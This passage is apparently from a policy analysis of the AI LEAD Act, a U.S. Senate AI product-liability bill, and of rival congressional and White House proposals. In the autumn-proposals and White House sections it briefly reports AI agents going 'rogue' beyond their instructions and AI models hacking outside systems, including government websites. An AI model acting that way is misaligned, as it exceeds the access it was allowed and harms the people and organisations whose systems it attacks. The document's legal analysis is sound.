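The Constitution does not forbid all retroactive civil liability. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made coal companies compensate miners who already had black lung disease. The Court accepted the law as a way to spread the cost of the disease, but said it would hesitate to approve retroactive liability as a deterrent. Supporters of the AI LEAD Act would therefore do better to defend its retroactive clause as a way to compensate victims. They could add that companies already owed a duty of care under state law and had no right to expect to escape liability for carelessness. That argument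 works for negligence, but not for strict liability or for kinds of harm that state law did not recognize. Congress could drop the retroactive clause and keep nearly all of the bill's incentive for companies to make safer products.

### Speech

Nicastro notes that the First Amendment protects social media platforms from a duty of care over the speech that their algorithms recommend, while its application to AI companies remains unsettled. The bill's finding that its rules do not affect expressive speech is plausible for a missing age check, but much less plausible for a claim that a chatbot distorted someone's behaviour, because the chatbot would usually have done this by persuading the person with words. The trial judge in *Garcia* distinguished an app's defects from its ideas, but that distinction would be harder to apply to claims of this kind.

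Liability may also make companies suppress harmless speech. Cato raised this concern about a different part of Blackburn's draft, a fine of up to $100,000 for chatbots that encourage suicide. It argued that platforms tend to read such rules broadly and can end up blocking information about how to find counselling. Damages could have the same effect. A claimant could in principle call a chatbot defective for refusing to mention a crisis line, but people rarely know what a cautious chatbot withheld from them, so most of the legal pressure on companies would be to have their chatbots say less.

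### Do courts need a statute?

Public Knowledge doubts that a new law is necessary, since existing product liability rules may already cover harm from AI. Lyons argues more generally that the law should focus on the harm rather than the tool. A job applicant rejected because of his race, he says, suffers the same injury whether the cause was a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm.

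The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) replies that judges are still unsure whether AI models are products and that the largest companies exploit this uncertainty. The San Francisco cases support this, since OpenAI still argues in them that ChatGPT is a service. The courts may well settle the question, but the delay hurts the families now in court.

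That argument supports a statute, but not necessarily this one. Lyons was writing mainly about laws such as Colorado's, which placed special duties on businesses that use AI for important decisions. The AI LEAD Act largely extends ordinary product law, so his criticism applies only where the bill goes further, as it does with its list of harms. A short law that classed AI as a product and left the rest to existing state rules would remove the main uncertainty and create less new doubt than a federal text with undefined terms.

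### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a very different approach in June 2025 with her *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (S. 2081), or RISE Act. In return for disclosure, it would protect developers from lawsuits over errors that an AI product makes while a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client.

To qualify, a developer must publish two documents before release and keep them up to date. A model card describes the training data, tests, intended uses and limitations. A model specification contains the instructions that shape the system's behaviour, including the hidden prompt it receives before a user types anything. The developer may redact trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also tell professionals about the product's known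 limitations and the ways it fails.

Suppose a hospital's AI tool misses a tumour and the radiologist relies on it. Under the AI LEAD Act, the patient could sue the developer. Under the RISE Act, she could sue the radiologist, but the developer would be immune if it had made the required disclosures and had not acted recklessly or wilfully. If the developer discovered on 1 March that the tool failed on a certain type of scan, it would have until 31 March to update its documents. If it missed that deadline, a patient injured on 10 April because of the missing update could sue the developer, but the missed deadline would not remove the developer's immunity for an injury on 20 March.

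The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) quotes her as saying that her bill, the RISE Act, "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI". She is right, because claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation would survive, as would claims from outside professional work, such as those of a teenager talking to a chatbot at home. The RISE Act and the AI LEAD Act therefore compete directly only over professional uses. For those uses, Lummis relies on the professional to catch the AI's mistakes, which is sensible when the professional has the time and knowledge to check. But a developer that had disclosed a flaw would have less financial reason to fix it. The RISE Act is more careful about timing than the AI LEAD Act, because it would cover only acts and omissions from 1 December 2025 onwards.

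### What happened to innovation in other industries?

Both sides predict how companies will respond to liability, and economists have tested similar predictions outside AI. Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared large American firms in the 1980s and found that those with higher liability insurance costs spent more of their revenue on research. The pattern reversed at very high liability costs. A correlation from a single period cannot prove that liability caused the spending, but it fits the idea that firms invest in safer designs to avoid lawsuits.

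The best evidence for the critics comes from medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients instead sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had far more money. Large suppliers then began to withdraw from the implant market. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants, which were the subject of the lawsuits. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the other devices after 1990. American firms also did worse than foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials abroad. This suggests that the loss of suppliers caused the decline.

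In 1998, Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they don't weigh that against the injuries that greater caution may have prevented.

They name AI as a field where the same thing could happen. Like DuPont, a model developer sells a general-purpose input to many small companies that could not pay a large judgment, and it may refuse to supply the riskiest ones. But DuPont sold a raw material and did not design the implants, whereas an AI developer designs the model and can often make it safer. An exemption like the 1998 one would therefore be harder to justify for AI developers.

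A second study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020 to see how companies respond to lawsuits over their own products. Mass lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. While one was in progress, the defendant was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the affected category. Other firms in that category also slowed down, but by less. The decline did not spread to other categories, patenting did not fall, and new product applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

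These results are fairly encouraging for the bill's supporters, but seven years is a long time in AI. A device maker can also pause work on one hip joint and carry on with heart valves, while an AI company may use a single model for tutoring, coding and companionship, so trouble in one market could affect all of them. A federal regulator also reviews many medical devices before sale, so the studies cannot show what liability does where no such review exists.

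Chatbot companies have already changed their products after lawsuits under existing law. Public Knowledge reports that Character.AI introduced a more restrictive model for minors and parental monitoring tools after Garcia sued. In 2025 the company announced an end to open-ended chats for users under 18. OpenAI made ChatGPT more restrictive after Adam Raine's death. These changes fit the supporters' theory that companies respond to the threat of liability, though bad publicity and the prospect of regulation may have mattered as much. Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for minors also resembles the suppliers' withdrawal from implants. Public Knowledge thinks offering minors safer versions is better than shutting them out.

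### How would jurors divide the blame?

Liability changes incentives only if juries assign responsibility to the companies that could have prevented the harm. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether jurors do this, using 199 Americans as mock jurors. Each read two of four invented cases, which included a voice-cloning scam and an AI system that deleted business data. They divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

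About 36% of the participants who passed the attention checks blamed the AI in at least one case. In 71 of the 97 judgments that did so, at least part of the AI's share of the blame later went to the victim or the user rather than the company. Some of this is arithmetic, because removing one party and scaling up the other shares makes each of them larger. After allowing for this, 26 of 95 judgments still shifted blame away from the company.

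One participant assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI was left out of the split, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the company's fell to 30%. In a state that reduces damages by the victim's share of the fault, the victim could recover at most $75,000 for a $100,000 injury, down from $90,000. If the user had no money and the company owed only its own share, the victim would collect $30,000.

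Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for companies and users who handle generative AI carelessly, so that the victim in this example could collect the full $75,000 from the company. Telling participants about that rule barely changed their findings, which suggests that jurors would not invent fault just to make a rich defendant pay. But the rule doesn't help the victim when the blame shifts to the victim alone, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgments.

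The participants worked alone from short written cases, without lawyers, witnesses or other jurors, and the researchers trained them to look for carelessness. A strict liability claim would focus a jury on the product instead, and might make it harder to treat the AI as a separate culprit. If a jury divided the fault anyway, the victim's compensation could depend on the bill's confused phrase about joint and several liability for a "portion" of the harm.

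## Would the bill override state law, and what became of it in Congress?

The AI LEAD Act would leave most state law in force. Section 304 of the U.S. Senate bill would preempt, or override, a state law only where it "conflicts with the provisions of this Act". The section would also let states adopt stronger protections that "align with the principles of harm prevention, accountability, and transparency". An injured person could sue under the new federal law, state law, or both.

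### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

The AI LEAD Act would set what lawyers call a federal floor, a minimum that states may exceed but not undercut. If Oregon required chatbot companies to check users' ages and let parents collect $5,000 for each child admitted without a check, section 304 would leave that law in force, even though the bill itself doesn't require age checks.

A federal ceiling would set the most that any state may demand. Oregon's law would be void, and a parent could bring only the federal claim, which would require her to prove that the chatbot injured her child.

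A moratorium would suspend state AI laws for a fixed period, and Congress would not have to replace them. Oregon parents would lose the $5,000 claim and have to rely on whatever older law the moratorium left in place, such as negligence. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill.

### When would a state law conflict?

Courts usually find a conflict when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress intended. Some cases under section 304 would be easy to decide. For example, the bill would override a state law requiring courts to enforce a chatbot company's contract terms even when they unreasonably limit liability, because the bill makes such terms unenforceable.

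Weaker state rules are harder to judge. If a state gives injured people two years to sue, someone who waits three years loses the state claim but still has the federal one, which has a four-year limit. Both deadlines can apply, so they probably don't conflict. A claimant might reply that Congress meant four years as a minimum everywhere, and the heading "Minimum protections" in section 304 slightly supports that reading. But the bill defines a "liability action" as a suit brought under section 301, which suggests that its rules govern only those suits.

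The same reasoning applies to a state safe harbor, a law that shields developers who follow an approved safety standard. A safe harbor limited to state claims would probably survive, but it would protect developers much less, since the people they injured could still sue under federal law. A state could not block those federal suits as well, because it cannot take away a right that Congress has created.

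A state law could also be stronger than the federal bill in one respect and weaker in another. For example, it might drop the requirement to prove a defect but cap damages at $250,000. Section 304 doesn't specify whether a judge should compare the two laws rule by rule or as a whole.

Developers could also challenge plainly stronger state laws. Leake & Andersson note that the bill's findings include a promise to remove barriers to interstate commerce, and a developer could argue that fifty sets of extra duties defeat that purpose. The Supreme Court has sometimes accepted such arguments despite a clause that seemed to protect state claims. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), it barred a state-law suit over a missing airbag, although the federal statute provided that meeting its safety standards did not exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability. But in that case federal regulators had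 deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices. The AI LEAD Act creates no such regulations, and section 304 expressly protects stronger state laws, so the developer's argument would be weak.

States could even raise the standard that applies in federal court. Under the bill's negligence claims, a product that violates an applicable safety statute counts as defective, and the bill doesn't limit this to federal statutes. If Oregon passed its age-check law to protect children from sexual conversations, a chatbot without the check would be defective with respect to that risk. The bill would therefore do little for developers who want a single national standard.

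Section 304 restrains only the AI LEAD Act itself, so it would not protect state AI laws if Congress suspended them through another statute. This limit matters for the proposals Congress considered in 2026.

### The argument over one national rule

People with the same complaint can have different rights depending on where they live. The Fulcrum gives the example of a worker fired by an algorithm, who has different legal options in Colorado than in a state with no AI law. Companies object to the cost of complying with different state laws. A developer that sells nationwide has to track each state's definitions, deadlines and paperwork, and a small firm has fewer lawyers to do it. Because developers cannot easily train a separate model for each state, the strictest large state may in effect set the rules for the whole country.

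Many Republicans also argue that regulation would help China. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Joni Ernst of Iowa said the country must keep innovating and not fall behind China, and Rick Scott of Florida argued similarly, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). This argument has some force against rules on how companies train models, which could slow their research directly, but less against liability. American carmakers and drug companies have long competed abroad while subject to fifty states' injury laws at home, and a Chinese developer that sells to Americans can face the same suits if a court has jurisdiction over it.

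Opponents of preemption reply that the states have acted while Congress has not. If Congress overrides state laws without passing an adequate replacement, people lose protections. State laws also let lawmakers try out a rule in one place before applying it nationwide. They do duplicate compliance work, but the burden varies with the type of law. Fifty different formats for a safety report would waste effort without making anyone safer, whereas companies in every other industry already insure against liability under fifty states' negligence laws. Congress could therefore standardize the technical duties of AI developers and leave compensation for injuries to the states.

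### The White House changes its emphasis

President Donald Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so Trump also asked his advisers to recommend a national framework that Congress could enact. The order told them not to propose preempting child safety laws, and it set no rule on who pays when AI injures someone.

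In March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that addressed liability, mostly to limit it. The White House urged Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalizing developers when third parties use their models unlawfully. In its recommendations on children, it warned against open-ended liability that could lead to excessive litigation. The AI LEAD Act is hard to reconcile with that advice because its strict liability claim covers foreseeable misuse and rests on an undefined "defective condition".

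Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that by October the White House wanted lawsuits, rather than new rules, to keep AI safe. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expected the policy to lead to conflicts over who would pay.

This position is closer to Durbin and Hawley's than the March framework was, but the administration was relying on existing law. Stanciuc cites experts who doubt that American law covers "rogue" AI agents, which act outside their instructions or limits. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues for three legal changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. The policy is also hard to reconcile with broad preemption. Most injury law is state law, so a White House that wants lawsuits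 to take the place of regulation has good reason not to preempt it.

### Blackburn's draft and the June draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included much of the AI LEAD Act in her far larger draft bill of March 2026. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, the draft closely matches S. 2937 on the kinds of claim, the harms covered, the exception for a "manifestly unreasonable" design, the liability of deployers and the ban on contract terms that waive rights.

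Blackburn added a duty of care for chatbots. Breaking it would count as an unfair or deceptive practice under the Federal Trade Commission Act, so the Commission could act without waiting for an injured person to sue. Her draft would also phase out Section 230, according to the business news site PYMNTS. That would remove one defence that S. 2937 leaves open. Her draft would restrict state law more than Durbin and Hawley's bill would. It would override state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but preserve generally applicable law, including judge-made common law.

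Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the main House proposal on 4 June. Their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act was a 269-page discussion draft, the kind of text lawmakers circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Two other Democrats and two other Republicans joined them in releasing it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists greater uniformity among the two sponsors' stated reasons for it.

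The draft would regulate large developers of frontier models by requiring them to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to outside audits, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Developers that failed to comply would face civil penalties and court orders. In exchange, the draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* called this perhaps the most controversial provision. The White House was also a possible obstacle because it had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported.

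The draft's three-year preemption is narrower than a moratorium on all state AI laws. Hujber, writing for the innovation policy group SSTI, notes that it spares common-law remedies, laws of general applicability, and laws on the use or deployment of AI. The families suing OpenAI in San Francisco could therefore continue with their negligence claims. A state statute that clarified judge-made product liability law by classifying frontier models as products would be at greater risk of preemption. It would apply only to AI, so it would not be a law of general applicability, and a developer could argue that liability for a model's design regulates how companies develop models.

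### The autumn proposals

In September, Senate negotiators were debating another approach, a responsibility to design safe AI products, with a role for federal courts, according to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). Under the version in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The negotiators called this a duty of care, but the government would check a company's precautions before anyone was hurt, whereas a negligence suit compensates someone afterwards.

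The negotiators also wanted the federal government to be able to block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Semafor identified them as Democrat Amy Klobuchar, Republican Ted Cruz and the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and judged theirs the only AI safety bill with a viable chance before 2027. Cruz said the bill addressed catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. A law confined to those risks would not help a family suing over a chatbot, and the override could leave them worse off if Congress drafted it broadly enough to cover state injury claims.

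Hawley returned to liability on 29 September, after AI companies disclosed several cases in which their models had hacked outside systems, including government websites. He announced a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to people who use agents to commit crimes. The same day, Trump met AI executives, who signed a set of safety commitments that he called "morally binding" but that would not by themselves give hacking victims a right to sue.

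Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, then introduced the bill (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Its standard, recklessness, is harder to meet than those in the AI LEAD Act. Recklessness normally means ignoring a known serious risk, so carelessness alone would not be enough. But the new bill deals with hacking, which the AI LEAD Act handles poorly. Hacking victims are often organizations, and the AI LEAD Act, on its literal wording, lets only individuals and governments' lawyers sue.

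At Hawley's hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said criminal law might not be enough because hacking offences can require proof of intent, a test written for human offenders. When an AI agent chooses the target, it is unclear whose intent counts. Ohm said that state injury law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already support civil suits, but he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Roll Call described Hawley's stance as at odds with much of his party.

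Trahan published a second draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, on 7 October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm by AI agents. For example, an agent run by someone else might delete a shop's customer records. The shop never agreed to the developer's terms and had no chance to choose a safer product, so its case for compensation is at least as good as a customer's. Trahan's June draft had mostly left this subject to state courts. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework for catastrophic risks the same day.

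House plans that followed in November would keep stronger state laws, which puts them closer to section 304 than to the June draft.

### Where S. 2937 stands

In the Senate, Hawley was the bill's only cosponsor for almost six months. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, and Angus King, a Maine independent, joined on 18 March 2026, and Blackburn joined the next day. The four cosponsors, two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent, are a small but unusually varied group for a Democrat's liability bill.

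The bill has not advanced beyond the Judiciary Committee. In June 2026 the legislative tracking service BillTrack50 still listed its referral there, on 29 September 2025, as the last action. There is no sign of a hearing since the referral, a markup (a committee session to amend and vote on a bill), or a companion bill in the House.

The same committee acted much faster on another Hawley bill, the GUARD Act. He introduced it on 28 October 2025, a month after the AI LEAD Act, and the committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026. The bill would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and create new crimes for companies whose AI solicits or produces sexual content with minors (Sen. Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). Parents whose children had died by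 suicide or harmed themselves stood beside him at the launch.

The GUARD Act probably moved faster largely because it is narrower. It sets a few rules for one kind of product and one group of users, and even the White House had exempted child safety from its plans for preemption. The AI LEAD Act would expose the makers of almost any decision-making software to suits by both adults and children. A senator who wants to protect teenagers from chatbots can vote for the GUARD Act without taking a position on the AI LEAD Act.

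The AI LEAD Act has little time left to become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when all pending bills expire. Durbin, its lead sponsor, did not seek re-election and leaves the Senate that day. If the bill expires, supporters would have to reintroduce it under a new number, with a new lead sponsor, and start over in committee.

Hawley's term runs until 2031, so he could reintroduce the bill himself. Welch, who also sits on the Judiciary Committee, would be a natural Democratic partner. A new version could also fix the drafting problems, including the bar on suits by businesses. Committee chairs come from the majority party and largely decide which bills get a hearing, so a change in control of the Senate can change a liability bill's chances. Even with a chair's support, most bills need 60 votes in the full Senate to overcome a filibuster.
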